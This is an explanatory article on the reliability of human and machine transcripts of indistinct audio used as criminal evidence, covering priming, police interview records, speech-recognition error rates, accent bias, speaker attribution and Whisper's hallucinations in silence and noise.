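# Machine-generated transcripts of poor-quality recordings as criminal evidence

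## Why courts need transcripts of recordings that are hard to hear

Forensic audio is any recording used as evidence, though specialists mostly use the term for recordings whose speech is hard to make out. Judges and jurors get a written transcript to help them follow such a recording, so a mistake in the transcript can change what the evidence appears to prove. In one British case, the police thought the people on a recording were discussing weights of drugs. Richard Rhodes, a director of the Forensic Voice Centre, a private speech laboratory, produced an independent transcript and found the speakers were talking about how much weight they could lift in the gym.

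The linguist Lauren Harrington reported the case in *Written evidence (POL0002)* to a House of Lords inquiry into police transcription in 2025. She thought the drugs version could feasibly have reached a jury if nobody had instructed an expert. She wrote that experts quite often find such errors in police transcripts, and that some of those transcripts clearly reflect what the police expected to hear about the crime they were investigating.

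### The recordings and the people who transcribe them

Investigators make some forensic recordings secretly, for example with a device under a car seat or on an undercover officer. Much of the rest comes from equipment installed or switched on for another purpose. Emergency lines pick up events in the background of a call, doorbell and security cameras record speech as well as pictures, police officers wear body cameras, and phones hold videos and voice messages. When a recording contains the offence itself, such as a threat to kill or a fraudulent transaction, the exact words matter a great deal.

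Lawyers call recordings that are hard to hear "indistinct". In *Transcripts of indistinct audio recordings*, McMahon and Fraser (2023) attribute the poor quality of many of these recordings to background noise, bad recording conditions and people talking over each other. Distance can also make speech hard to hear, since the important words may come from someone well away from the officer wearing a body camera. A transcriber can replay the recording but can't ask the speaker to repeat a word or correct a mistake, as a listener in conversation can.

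A small number of phonetically trained experts in Britain transcribe indistinct audio for the courts, but Harrington thinks it very likely that most recordings with relevant speech never reach one. The officer on the case may not know that such experts exist, may judge the sound good enough, or may not have the money. The officer then writes down what he or she hears, and the transcript goes into evidence if nobody contests it. Civilian typists also do some of this work. Harrington and her colleagues sent freedom of information requests to all 43 territorial police forces in England and Wales, and several replied that the typists who transcribe police interviews now also transcribe body-camera, phone and doorbell recordings. Whether a recording goes to a laboratory or a typist may depend on which force has it.

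In Australia, police investigators also commonly prepare or help to prepare the transcripts of covert recordings. Courts there may treat an officer who has listened many times as an "ad hoc expert", who may give opinion evidence based on that listening alone. French and Fraser (2018), in *Why "Ad Hoc Experts" Should Not Provide Transcripts of Indistinct Forensic Audio*, argue that these officers' transcripts are very likely to be unreliable. In Britain, Rhodes has seen good police transcripts and police employees who transcribe well, but also transcripts that leave out much of the speech and some that supply words where the sound is too poor to transcribe or nobody is speaking.

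### A record, an aid and a substitute

A transcript of clear speech is mainly a convenience. Kate Haworth, a forensic linguist at Aston University and a former barrister, told the House of Lords Public Services Committee, in its *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), that people need something to skim-read and "you cannot skim-hear". Lawyers use the transcript to find a passage, to mark what the jury should not hear and to follow along while the recording plays. If the typist gets a word wrong, anyone who doubts it can play the passage and has a fair chance of hearing the error, because the speech can be understood without the transcript.

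A transcript of an indistinct recording is meant to help people make out the words. Helen Fraser, who directs a research hub on language in forensic evidence at the University of Melbourne, compared a reliable transcript to television subtitles, which let viewers hear a line once they have read it. Some recordings would be useless in court without a transcript.

Courts also use transcripts in place of the recording. Lord Bradley, a member of the committee, had once sat on a jury in Manchester that could not hear a child's video evidence. The court adjourned to produce a transcript, and the jurors reached their conclusions from it. Jurors who only read a transcript miss the speaker's tone, hesitations and emphasis, and this can affect a verdict. In *For the Record*, Deamer describes an experiment that she and her colleagues designed to test how transcription affects interview evidence. Haworth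 told the committee about experimental work by Deamer and the linguist James Tompkinson, with about 250 participants, in which one group heard an interview and another read the transcript. The groups differed significantly on whether they thought the interviewee was telling the truth. Tompkinson added that the direction of the difference depends on the interviewee and on many other factors.

A court can repair that loss by playing the recording, but this remedy fails when the transcript is used as an aid to unclear speech, which makes the aid the most dangerous of these uses. A juror who doubts the transcript has to compare it with the sound. The juror can't make out the speech without the text, but once the text is in view, the sound seems to match it. A wrong transcript can produce that match as well as a right one, so the match proves very little.

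Psychologists and linguists call this effect priming. Seeing or expecting certain words makes a listener hear them. People understand speech by combining the sounds with what they already know, and they rely more on what they know when the sounds are poor. McMahon and Fraser point out that a lawyer or judge who checks a recording against the transcript is subject to the same effect, and may form a confident but inaccurate understanding of the evidence.

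Harrington writes that, in practice, the legal system often leaves jurors to judge the quality of a forensic transcript, even though they have the transcript because they cannot understand the recording alone. Because they depend on the transcript, they cannot also assess it.

Jurors may also miss words that the recording does contain, so their failure to hear a phrase does not show that the transcript is wrong. Tompkinson described a transcriber who replays a phrase many times through good headphones, and a jury that then hears it in a courtroom with different acoustics. Rhodes has known courts to play poor recordings over loudspeakers in rooms that echoed so much that the speech was extremely hard to follow. Harrington expects jurors in that position to rely on the transcript even more.

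### Why nobody knows how accurate these transcripts are

Scoring a transcript requires a correct version to compare it with. Researchers who test transcription on clear recordings or scripted speech have one, called the ground truth, so they can count the wrong words and report a figure such as the word error rate. For a poor covert recording, Harrington writes, it is "practically impossible" to know what people really said. The speakers may not remember, and if one of them is the defendant, the court has reason to doubt a recollection that helps their case. A second transcript from an expert is better evidence than an investigating officer's guess, but it is still an interpretation. Experts' reports normally acknowledge this and allow for revision if further information turns up.

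Fraser told the committee that a garbled passage is obviously wrong, but a sensible-looking one will probably be accepted unless somebody has a good reason to question it. The errors that come to light therefore over-represent cases where the wording looked odd or one side paid for a second opinion. Haworth (2018), in *Tapes, transcripts and trials*, repeats two examples from the linguists Coulthard and Johnson in which the error fit the suspected crime better than the real words did. In a secret recording of a man later accused of making ecstasy, a police transcriber heard "hallucinogenic" where the man had said "German". In a police interview, a murder suspect with a strong West Indian accent said that he got on a train and "show[ed] a man ticket", but the transcript read "shot a man to kill".

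The number of wrongful convictions that such errors have caused is just as uncertain. Fraser's group has tried several times to estimate it but has found no database from which to sample cases with indistinct audio. Barristers were less worried in a later session of the Public Services Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025). Harpreet Sandhu, speaking for the Bar Council, said that he and his fellow witnesses had looked for a case in which the Court of Appeal had to consider a miscarriage of justice from inadequate recording or transcription, and had found none. Harrington, by contrast, refers to documented cases in which a mistranscription led or almost led to a wrongful conviction. The barristers' search offers little reassurance about indistinct audio, because a defendant cannot appeal against an error that nobody has noticed.

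### How English courts read police interviews aloud

Transcripts can stand in for recordings even when people can mostly understand the audio, as with police interviews of suspects. Before the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, officers in England and Wales wrote up interviews afterwards from memory, and in several notorious cases they distorted or invented what the suspect had said. The Act brought in audio recording. Civilian typists employed by the police now turn most of these recordings into a Record of Taped Interview. One force told researchers that its 14 full-time transcribers produce 80 to 90 transcripts a week.

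At trial, the prosecution usually presents the police interview by reading extracts from its transcript aloud. A police witness, who may not have conducted the interview, reads the interviewer's questions, and the prosecutor reads the suspect's answers. English law admits the transcript as a "copy" of the recording. Haworth disputed that description in a 2018 study. She compared recordings from several police forces with the official records, examined how two interviews with Harold Shipman, a doctor tried for murdering 15 of his patients, were presented in court, and talked to a group of typists at one force.

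She found changes at each step. In a 15-minute interview about an affray, the official record covered only about seven minutes of the talk and omitted or summarised the rest. The suspect had asked why the officers did not go away and leave him alone. The typist left out his question, kept the interviewer's explanation and added that the officers had felt "concern for him", which nobody says in that part of the recording. At Shipman's trial, the police witness read out a question that depended entirely on Shipman's use of the word "but", and left that word out. The prosecutor had to ask him to read it again.

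Typists could also describe a suspect's silence differently, one writing "no audible reply" and another "defendant refuses to reply". The difference matters because juries in England and Wales may hold it against defendants if they rely at trial on something they did not mention in interview.

Haworth describes the sample as very small. The study shows how interview records can go wrong, but not how often they do. However, she told the committee in 2025 that her later research had not contradicted it and that practice had not changed. Sandhu and Sam Skinner, who represented the Criminal Bar Association, defended the system. They said that barristers listen to the recordings, correct the transcript between them and play an excerpt when the way a suspect said something matters. Playing all the interviews in a murder trial would take three or four days. Police officers sounded less sure in the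 Public Services Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025). Detective Inspector Richard Kempshall of the Metropolitan Police said that review often compounds errors in transcripts, and that he had come across multiple errors in a trial the week before.

Haworth thinks how often errors occur is probably not the most important question here, because a court can avoid the risk by using the recording. That argument is strong for most interviews but much weaker for recordings from a bugged car, where jurors who hear the recording still need somebody to tell them what the words are.

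### From the recording to the jury

Software increasingly produces the first draft of these transcripts. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text, essentially by finding the most probable sequence of words for the sounds. It can therefore turn a broken-off or unclear phrase into a fluent but incorrect sentence.

Software can transcribe a recording early in a case, because some police storage systems now offer a transcript at the click of a button. By 2025, several forces in England and Wales were exploring automatic speech recognition (ASR) for body-camera footage and emergency calls. Even when a transcript has the right words, it can attribute them to the wrong person. *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) reports that Northeastern University researchers found that AI transcription of body-camera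 footage often gets the speakers wrong.

Once the transcript is in the case file, investigators can read it before they listen to the recording. An officer or typist may check it against the audio, and lawyers on both sides then work from the resulting version. If anyone instructs an independent expert, it is often after the investigation has already relied on the police transcript. The judge settles any dispute about whether jurors may have the transcript and, if allowed, they read it as they listen. By then, almost everyone who has checked the recording has read the transcript first.

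## How speech recognition handles poor audio

Speech recognition software makes few errors on clear speech but far more on the kinds of recording disputed in court. On a leading public benchmark in November 2026, the best systems got about one word in 23 wrong. Researchers tested two current models on real police radio the same year, and both got more than one word in three wrong.

### From sound wave to text

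Older systems worked in three stages. An acoustic model matched the recording to speech sounds, a pronunciation model matched those sounds to written characters, and a language model assembled the characters into likely words and phrases. Modern "end-to-end" systems do all of this in a single neural network trained on years' worth of recordings paired with transcripts. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) explains that the result is still a prediction of the most probable words for the sounds.

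Whisper, an open speech recognition model from OpenAI that many other products build on, takes in up to 30 seconds of sound at a time and measures the energy at each pitch. A part of the network called the encoder turns these measurements into a list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds, and each list also reflects the sounds around it. Another part, the decoder, then writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the encoder's output and the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. In the simplest setting, it writes the most probable one.

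The probability of a whole transcript w₁ … wₙ for a recording X is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ | X) = P(w₁ | X) × P(w₂ | w₁, X) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, X)

Each word the software writes after the first depends on the earlier words as well as on the sound. When speech is clear, usually only one word plausibly fits the sound. But if a door slams over a word, several words may fit what is left of it about equally well, and the software uses the surrounding text to choose between them. If a noisy recording fits "gum" and "gun" equally well, the software will write whichever word its training has made more likely in that sentence.

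The trade-off is easier to see in the older design, which looked for the word sequence W with the highest value of P(X | W) × P(W). Here P(X | W) measures how well the words fit the sound X, and P(W) measures how likely people are to say them. As the recording gets worse, the values of P(X | W) for rival phrases move closer together, so P(W) has more influence on the result. The system can then choose a common phrase over the unusual one the speaker used.

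Harrington and colleagues found examples of this even in good recordings. One speaker said "for long time" and the software wrote "for a long time". Another began "I don't know", broke off, and started a new sentence with "pop culture is", which he also abandoned. The software joined the two fragments into "I don't know what pop culture is", an admission the speaker never made.

Some systems rely less on context. *Too Good to Be True* (De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) describes a simpler method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), that does not model how one piece of output text depends on another. CTC systems make more linguistic mistakes as a result, and developers often add a separate language model to correct them. These systems still use some context. In *Under the Hood* (2025), Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen covered single speech sounds with noise, or replaced them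 with noise or silence, in English words and in invented words such as "nastonomy". They then examined the internal layers of wav2vec 2.0, a CTC system from Meta. The properties of the damaged sound were easier to recover when it came from a real word, so the system's knowledge of words was already affecting how it represented the sound.

A plain transcript shows only the words the system scored highest. A reader cannot tell when another phrase scored nearly as high, or which words the system chose based more on the surrounding text than on the recording.

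### What the word error rate counts

Researchers score a transcript by lining it up with a reference transcript made by people. They count the words that the software replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I), and divide by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

A problem with word error rate is that it gives every error the same weight. Harrington and colleagues use the example "I was at home", which has four words, so a single error of any kind gives a word error rate of 25%.

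| Machine transcript | Error | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| He was at home | 1 substitution | 1/4 = 25% |
| I was home | 1 deletion | 1/4 = 25% |
| I was not at home | 1 insertion | 1/4 = 25% |

If a suspect says "I was at home" in a police interview, transcribing it as "I was home" does no harm. Transcribing it as "He was at home" gives the alibi to someone else, and "I was not at home" removes it.

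The rate also depends on what researchers count. Before scoring, they usually "normalise" both texts, for example by removing punctuation and writing numbers in the same form. Many also delete fillers such as "um", although a hesitation may matter when a jury judges an answer. The rate can exceed 100%, because software can add more words than the speaker said. In one of de Oliveira and colleagues' tests, Whisper repeated itself so often that its error rate passed 2,000%.

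Standard scoring also does not measure whether words are attributed to the right speaker. A transcript of a conversation between two suspects could have a word error rate of zero and still attribute every line to the wrong suspect.

### Benchmark scores and police radio

The Open ASR Leaderboard is a public ranking of speech recognition systems. It averages each system's word error rates over several sets of recordings, which for English include audiobooks, TED talks, podcasts, company earnings calls, European Parliament speeches and meetings (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, *Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2025). The best average was 5.42% in March 2026, and Harrington and colleagues put it at about 4.4% on 25 November. The top system's error rate was around 2% for read speech and between 5% and 12% for spontaneous speech. In 2005, state-of-the-art systems had error rates of 20% to 30%.

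These figures show real progress, but most people in the recordings are speaking to an audience and want to be understood. The scoring also removes punctuation and fillers. A low score is therefore little guide to how well a system would transcribe two people muttering in a moving car.

Police radio comes closer to the recordings in criminal cases. It is noisy and full of short messages, codes and local names. Chaparala, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio*, tested Whisper large-v3 and Qwen3-ASR, a newer open model, on a little over two hours of radio traffic from each of two American cities. Both models also appear on the leaderboard, so their scores there can be compared with their scores on police radio.

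| System | Leaderboard average, March 2026 | Baltimore police radio | Chicago police radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 5.8% | 36.1% | 34.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.4% | 36.9% | 43.5% |

The error rates on police radio are about five or six times as high, even though the researchers adjusted their scoring so that writing the radio code "10-4" as "ten four" did not count as an error. Unlike a speaker in a covert recording, an officer on the radio holds the microphone close and means to be heard. That should help the software, but the jargon and the quality of the channel make the task harder. Retraining Qwen3-ASR on its own transcripts of police radio, after removing the ones that looked wrong, lowered its error rate to 35.0% in Baltimore and 30.5% in Chicago.

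The average log-probability, a confidence score that summarises how probable a model calculated its own words to be, was little help in identifying which Baltimore transcripts police should distrust. Chaparala and colleagues filtered nearly 24 hours of Whisper transcripts using a cut-off that Whisper uses to trigger another attempt at a passage. This removed well under an hour, and the error rate of the rest fell only from 41.1% to 40.3%, because the model had assigned high probabilities to a great deal of wrong text.

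The researchers had more success when they used a general-purpose language model to discard transcripts that seemed implausible for police radio. This removed about a third of the material and lowered the error rate of the remaining Baltimore transcripts to 34.0%. But a plausibility check cannot catch a wrong transcript that makes sense. When the team repeated the transcribing, filtering and retraining, the language model accepted more transcripts each time and the error rate among them rose. The researchers suspect that the transcripts were becoming more plausible without necessarily becoming more accurate.

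### The band rehearsal tests

Lawyers often ask whether software could settle what people said on an indistinct recording. Debbie Loakes, a phonetician at the University of Melbourne, tried to answer them using 44.2 seconds of a band rehearsal that one of the musicians had streamed from an iPhone. In the clip, four people say 116 words at varying distances from the phone, talking over each other and the instruments. Loakes could verify the words because one of the speakers confirmed the transcript and she also had the video. For comparison, she used an 8-second clip of one woman introducing herself clearly into a phone.

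Loakes (2022), in *Does Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) Have a Role*, reports that one service returned an error message for the rehearsal, while another, Descript, produced three words, one of them slightly wrong. Descript got between 88% and 96% of the clear clip right, depending on how strictly she marked it. She also tried forced alignment, in which software matches each word of an existing transcript to a moment in the recording. Even with the correct transcript, the program placed the words "from the top" over drumming and laughter. Such a program will also place words that nobody said, so a neat alignment doesn't prove that a transcript is right.

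In 2023 Loakes repeated the test on eight newer systems and reported the results in *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio* (2024). Whisper produced the best result, in June of that year. It wrote about 80 words, of which about 58 were correct, for a word error rate of 50%. With an .mp3 copy of the same recording, the error rate was 57.6%. The file format made no difference with the clear clip. Compression changes the sound slightly, which may be enough to change the software's wording when a recording is already poor.

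The results also changed over time. In March, Whisper transcribed only 21 words, all from the one woman in the band and all correct. By June it produced far more text, including some of the men's speech. When Loakes ran the same .wav file again in August, it produced still more, but more of it was wrong, and the error rate rose slightly. She could not establish why, since users of commercial systems cannot see what has changed between versions. The clip is so short that each word moves the error rate by almost a percentage point, so this rise is weak evidence that Whisper had become worse in general, but better evidence that two runs on the same exhibit can produce different words.

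Some of the errors would have worried a lawyer. When one musician asked, "You gonna give us a hand signal or tell us what you do", a system called Sonix transcribed it as "How are you gonna go through this with the High Court, huh?" In one of the August runs, a question about "another big drum fill" became "What about not being comfortable with my weight?", although Whisper got most of the phrase right from the other file format. The March transcript missed 82% of the words but contained no false ones, so it could well be safer to use in a police investigation.

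Loakes concluded that software was unsuitable for forensic transcription and that people should do the work, but the human scores she cites are not much higher than the software's. Forty transcribers worked on a section of the same rehearsal recording, and the best 11 got between 50% and 62% of it right. Whisper's best score would have put it near the bottom of that group. These scores suggest that nobody should rely on a single transcript of such a recording, whether a person or a program made it.

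Results in other tests from the period varied just as widely. *Analysing the performance of automated transcription tools*, by Harrington, Love and Wright, tested 12 commercial tools on the same indistinct recording. According to Loakes, the best tool matched 70% of the known words and the worst 13.9%. One tool transcribed "chicken tikka masala" as "she can take". All of these systems are now several generations old, so their scores don't indicate how well current software would perform on the same clips.

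### Errors in good recordings

Harrington and colleagues studied the mistakes a recent system makes in favourable conditions. They used recordings of 13 men aged 19 to 29 from Bradford and Leicester, chatting in pairs about their hobbies, daily lives and heritage. Each man sat in a quiet room and wore a microphone at his neck. The researchers extracted about five minutes of each man's speech, so that the software never had to separate two voices, and ran the extracts through CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper designed to transcribe hesitations accurately and produce less text that nobody spoke.

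The researchers counted 1,341 errors, about 10% of the content. Substitutions made up 59% of the errors, deletions about 37% and insertions about 4%. The conventional method would have given a higher count. For example, the researchers counted "some of us" for "summer's" as one error, not three. The three researchers also made the reference transcripts by correcting the software's output in turn, so the total excludes any mistake that all of them missed.

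The substitutions often affected words that matter to investigators. Pronouns were the most common, at 17.3% of them, followed by nouns and verbs. In 17 cases the software swapped one pronoun for another in an otherwise correct passage, as when "both of us" became "both of you". It transcribed "Bradford" correctly 12 times out of 16 and elsewhere wrote "Brazil" or "profile". It also changed "I did look at that" to "I didn't look at that". The researchers judged that 88.5% of the substitutions lost the original meaning, though not every loss was serious. About half of all the substitutions still made sense in context.

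Most deletions were small, and around 30% came where a speaker hesitated or broke off. But in one recording, the software skipped 11 seconds of continuous speech, roughly 50 words. Larger insertions, known as hallucinations, were almost absent except for one 15-word utterance that the software transcribed twice.

The error count excludes 69 places where three trained linguists could not reach a reliable interpretation of the speech. The software's output for these places is the most worrying result for forensic use. It produced words for 57 of them and left out the other 12 without marking a gap, whereas a careful human transcriber would mark such passages as unintelligible. Since the passages have no agreed wording, nobody can say how many of the software's versions were right. This speech was recorded in a quiet room, and a recording from a bugged car will contain many more unclear passages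 for the software to fill in.

### Accents, mumbling and individual voices

Error rates also vary widely between speakers around the 10% average. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features*, analysed the same 13 recordings individually and found word error rates from 3.06% to 32.39%. Nine of the men had rates between 6% and 8.5%, and one, whom the researchers call Matthew, accounted for almost 400 of the errors.

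Matthew speaks quickly and mumbles, or in phoneticians' terms, has a lax vocal tract. His tongue and lips do not fully reach the positions that distinguish one sound from another, so the recording contains less information for the software to use. He also often breaks off or repeats himself in the middle of a word, which makes the next word harder to predict. Nihal, who had the fewest errors, spoke almost as fast but pronounced his words precisely, so speed alone did not cause the errors. Hesitation alone did not cause them either, because CrisperWhisper correctly transcribed 93% of the men's "uh"s and "um"s. Its accuracy on broken or repeated words was between 30% and 56%.

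The researchers attribute the errors in transcribing a third man, Jake, to his accent. Like many people in West Yorkshire, he shortens "the" until it almost disappears, and he pronounces some vowels differently from southern speakers. Harrington found a similar pattern in 2023, when she tested three commercial systems on speakers of Standard Southern British English and West Yorkshire English, using studio recordings and copies with added noise. Loakes reports that the best system had an error rate of 13.9% on studio recordings of the southern speakers and 15.4% on the noisy copies. The highest error rate was 42.5%, for another company's system on noisy West Yorkshire speech.

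Most errors for the southern speakers were missing words, while most for the Yorkshire speakers were replaced words, as when "I had a bit of dessert" became "I had a bit of Giza". A defendant with a regional accent may therefore face a transcript with more false words as well as more errors overall. The usual explanation is that the training recordings include too few speakers with such accents. In 2020, American researchers found average error rates of 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers across five leading systems. Those systems are out of date, but the Yorkshire results suggest that performance is still uneven.

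People also have trouble with unfamiliar accents. Harrington (2024), in *Towards improving transcripts of audio recordings in the criminal justice system*, compared human and automatic transcripts and found that the transcripts were significantly worse with more background noise and substantially worse for unfamiliar accents. A court therefore cannot solve the problem just by giving the recording to a human transcriber who doesn't know the speaker's accent.

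A speaker's accent is also a poor guide to how accurate the software will be. In 2023 Harrington and Vincent Hughes tested Amazon's system on clear recordings of 99 people with the same accent. The error rates still ranged from 11.2% to 33%, and speaking rate was the only feature of voice or speech they measured that helped predict them. A police force that relies on a vendor's average figure therefore knows little about how accurate a particular suspect's transcript will be.

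### Overlap, distance and who said what

In the York study, each of the 13 men wore a microphone at the neck and was recorded separately. A body camera records a suspect from further away and picks up other people's voices too. As a speaker moves away from the microphone, the direct sound of the voice weakens while the noise and echoes stay about as loud, so the end of one word blurs into the start of the next. When two people talk at once, their voices overlap in pitch and time, and the software has to separate them before it can recognise any words.

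*DeEscalWild* (2026), a project to build police training material from real encounters, reports that wind, sirens, radio interference and camera movement frequently caused missing and wrong words. Software also has to work out which stretches of speech come from the same person, a task that engineers call diarisation. In these recordings, when someone new arrived on the scene, the software sometimes assigned their speech to a person it had already labelled. The labels could also change partway through a conversation, for example after somebody gave their name, and they became less reliable in recordings of more than 40 minutes.

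The largest test on police video, *AI vs. human transcription* (Reid, Abeyta and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It compared AI transcripts with human-edited ones for 176 body-camera videos from a large American police department, with about 23 hours of footage from 73 incidents. The AI transcripts shared much of the wording of the human-edited ones but were noticeably worse at identifying speakers and matching them to their words, especially when several people were involved.

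The result on wording deserves some caution because the researchers measured how similar the texts were, and one of two very similar texts can contain a "not" that the other lacks. If the editors started from the AI version, as the term "human-edited" suggests, some of the agreement would be automatic. The result on speakers is harder to dismiss, because starting from the AI version should have made the AI look better there too.

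Reid and colleagues recommend AI transcripts for searching large collections of video but not for purposes that depend on who said what. Most disputed evidence does depend on that. "It's in the car" may be a confession if the driver said it and an accusation if the passenger did. An officer searching for every video that mentions a car would find the recording whoever was speaking.

### Whether people do better

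Some recent systems beat human listeners in laboratory noise. Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, played sentences to native speakers of British English and to several systems. They mixed the speech with steady static or pub noise and recorded some of it through a cotton face mask. According to the University of Zurich's summary, *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, Whisper large-v3 did significantly better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where they did equally well. The sentences had no context and were hard to predict, so the software could not have succeeded by guessing from the words alone.

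De Oliveira and colleagues found a larger gap. They asked 20 people to transcribe short recordings with background noise, some of it slightly louder than the speech, and let them replay each one. The listeners got 85.6% of the words right, compared with 94.1% for Whisper Large v3 Turbo and 95.0% for Parakeet, a model from Nvidia. Noise explains only part of the difference, because Whisper also did better on clean recordings, with 98.1% against the listeners' 95.1%. Noise lowered the listeners' accuracy by nearly ten percentage points and Whisper's by four. Cleaning the recordings with enhancement software made the listeners and both models less accurate, which is relevant to police forces that enhance audio before transcribing it.

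Software no longer always fails in noise, but the experiments showing this added noise to recordings of one person speaking at a time. Echo seems to change the result. Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, measured how loud speech had to be, relative to noise, for Whisper and for people to recognise half the words. In echoing rooms, with German speech, Whisper needed the speech to be at least 5.9 decibels louder than people did, or nearly four times the speech power for the same noise. Some of that gap comes from the language, since Whisper handles German less well than English. The researchers estimate that, without echo, Whisper could beat people with normal hearing on American English.

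People may outperform software by even more when speech overlaps. In *Moravec's Paradox* (2025), listeners repeated a target speaker's sentence correctly 92% of the time over competing voices, whereas a speech recognition model produced largely unintelligible text. The model also got more than 80% of words wrong in heavy noise, which is hard to reconcile with the Zurich and Hamburg experiments. The study is weaker evidence than the others because it had only nine volunteers and took some of its human figures from earlier research. However, its finding on overlap is consistent with the trouble software has with speakers in police video.

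The police radio scores cannot settle the question because they include no human results for comparison. University students wrote the reference transcripts for Baltimore, so the scores measure how far the software departed from the students' version, but not how often another group of people would have done so.

Even where software scores better overall than human listeners, it makes different mistakes. According to the Zurich summary, listeners who couldn't make out a whole sentence tended to write down part of it. In the hardest conditions, the older wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish, which readers can recognize as an error. Whisper tended to write complete, grammatical sentences and was more likely to fill the gaps with completely wrong information.

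*Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* reports a similar difference for Arabic speech in noise. Sighted listeners with normal hearing left out 19% of the words and added 6%, while Whisper left out 7% and added 19%. A lawyer reading Whisper's transcript would see fewer gaps than in the listeners' version, but more words that nobody had said.

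## Hallucination in speech recognition

Speech recognition software can add words to a transcript that have no source in the recording. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a clip in which someone says "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper wrote "Take the bread and add butter" and then continued, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." When the researchers ran the same clip again, the extra sentence was about dipping sticks in egg wash.

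Transcribing "pick" as "take" is a mishearing, because the two short words sound a little alike. The sentence about the mixing bowl is a hallucination, because nothing the speaker said at that point could have been misheard as those words. For *HALAS*, a collection of hallucinations from real recordings, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) told annotators to mark any text with "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio.

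The boundary is less clear for single words. In the November 2026 British study of 13 young men, Harrington and colleagues judged that 68.5% of the software's substitutions sounded at least partly like the real words. The rest did not, as when "disabled kids" became "several kids". Most researchers would call this error a substitution, because it replaces words the man said. Harrington and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for longer additions unrelated to the speech in both sound and meaning, whereas the *HALAS* annotators also marked single words such as "you" as hallucinations. Researchers also disagree about looping, in which software repeats a word or phrase over and over. These choices can greatly change a published hallucination rate.

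### Why software writes when nobody is speaking

When speech is clear, the sound X largely settles which word Whisper's decoder writes next. Silence or steady noise favours no word in particular, so X drops out of the calculation and only the text so far is left:

P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁, X) ≈ P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

The decoder is then predicting each word from the words before it. After "thanks", the word "for" is likely, and after "thanks for", so is "watching". Each new word makes the next one easier to predict, so the result is usually fluent.

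The decoder leaves a silent passage blank only if it rates the end of the text as more probable than any first word. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, argues that speech recognition systems get little training in this because developers usually cut their training recordings down to the parts with speech. Cutting also hides the problem from researchers. Zolkepli searched two collections for clips in which Whisper repeated itself in a loop or wrote words where a speech detector detected no speech. Such clips made up 0.41% of a collection of podcasts and YouTube audio cut to the speech, and 54.7% of a collection of uncut YouTube audio.

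As a safeguard, Whisper estimates the probability that a passage contains no speech and, by default, discards the text if that probability is above 0.6. But the same decoder produces both the text and this estimate (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*), so both can be wrong at once. Some of the software that companies use to run Whisper on their servers omits the check.

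CTC systems such as wav2vec 2.0 are less prone to hallucination, because they do not predict each word from the ones before it and can output a blank for each short slice of sound. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that, when given city noises such as drilling and engines, Whisper large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of them and a CTC system for 13.52%. More than half of Whisper's outputs were just the word "so", but 8.5% of its hallucinations were longer than five tokens.

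Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, looked for where in the network the text stops reflecting the audio. In two Nvidia systems, one of them a CTC system, they bypassed the encoder's layers one at a time. Bypassing a middle layer made little difference. When they bypassed the last layer, the CTC system's text shared no four-word sequence with the correct transcript for almost every clip, and the other system's text diverged in most clips.

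The damaged systems, however, produced gibberish or repetition, and none of the 354 outputs that the researchers classified was a fluent invention. The researchers conclude that a system must lose contact with the sound to hallucinate, but that this loss alone is not enough. A fluent invention also needs something that keeps producing good sentences, and Whisper's decoder is a plausible candidate. The experiment cannot confirm this, because neither system was Whisper and bypassing a layer is an artificial kind of damage.

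### Tests with silence and noise

Recordings without speech make hallucinations easy to count, because any words in the transcript must be wrong. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 such files, mostly everyday sounds with some artificial noise and silence. Whisper produced text for 40.3% of them. A quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and a tenth were "thanks for watching". Others credited a subtitling website, which suggests that Whisper learned these phrases from video captions.

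The length of a recording mattered more than the kind of sound. When the researchers cut or extended 200 sounds to fixed lengths, Whisper produced text for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the 30-second versions. The same sound could also produce different words at different lengths, so the words did not depend on the sound alone.

To test the effect of pauses, the team then took 80 short speech clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it or both. They detected hallucinations in 0.3% of the results when the added sound lasted one second and in 44.5% when it lasted 30 seconds. Adding pure silence also caused hallucinations. The researchers counted only loops and phrases on their list of common hallucinations, so they would have missed any other invented sentence that was not on the list. Recordings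 from a bugged car that sits empty between conversations would have much longer gaps.

Other tests of the same model give very different rates. Zolkepli made 42 recordings of faint background hiss, and Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of them. If a lone full stop counts as output, the rate is 100%. *Calm-Whisper* reports a rate of 99.97% on a set of city noises, but Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found text for 76.08% of the same noises with Whisper's no-speech check turned on. A hallucination rate for Whisper therefore means little unless the recordings, settings and counting rule are also given.

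### Hallucinations in recorded speech

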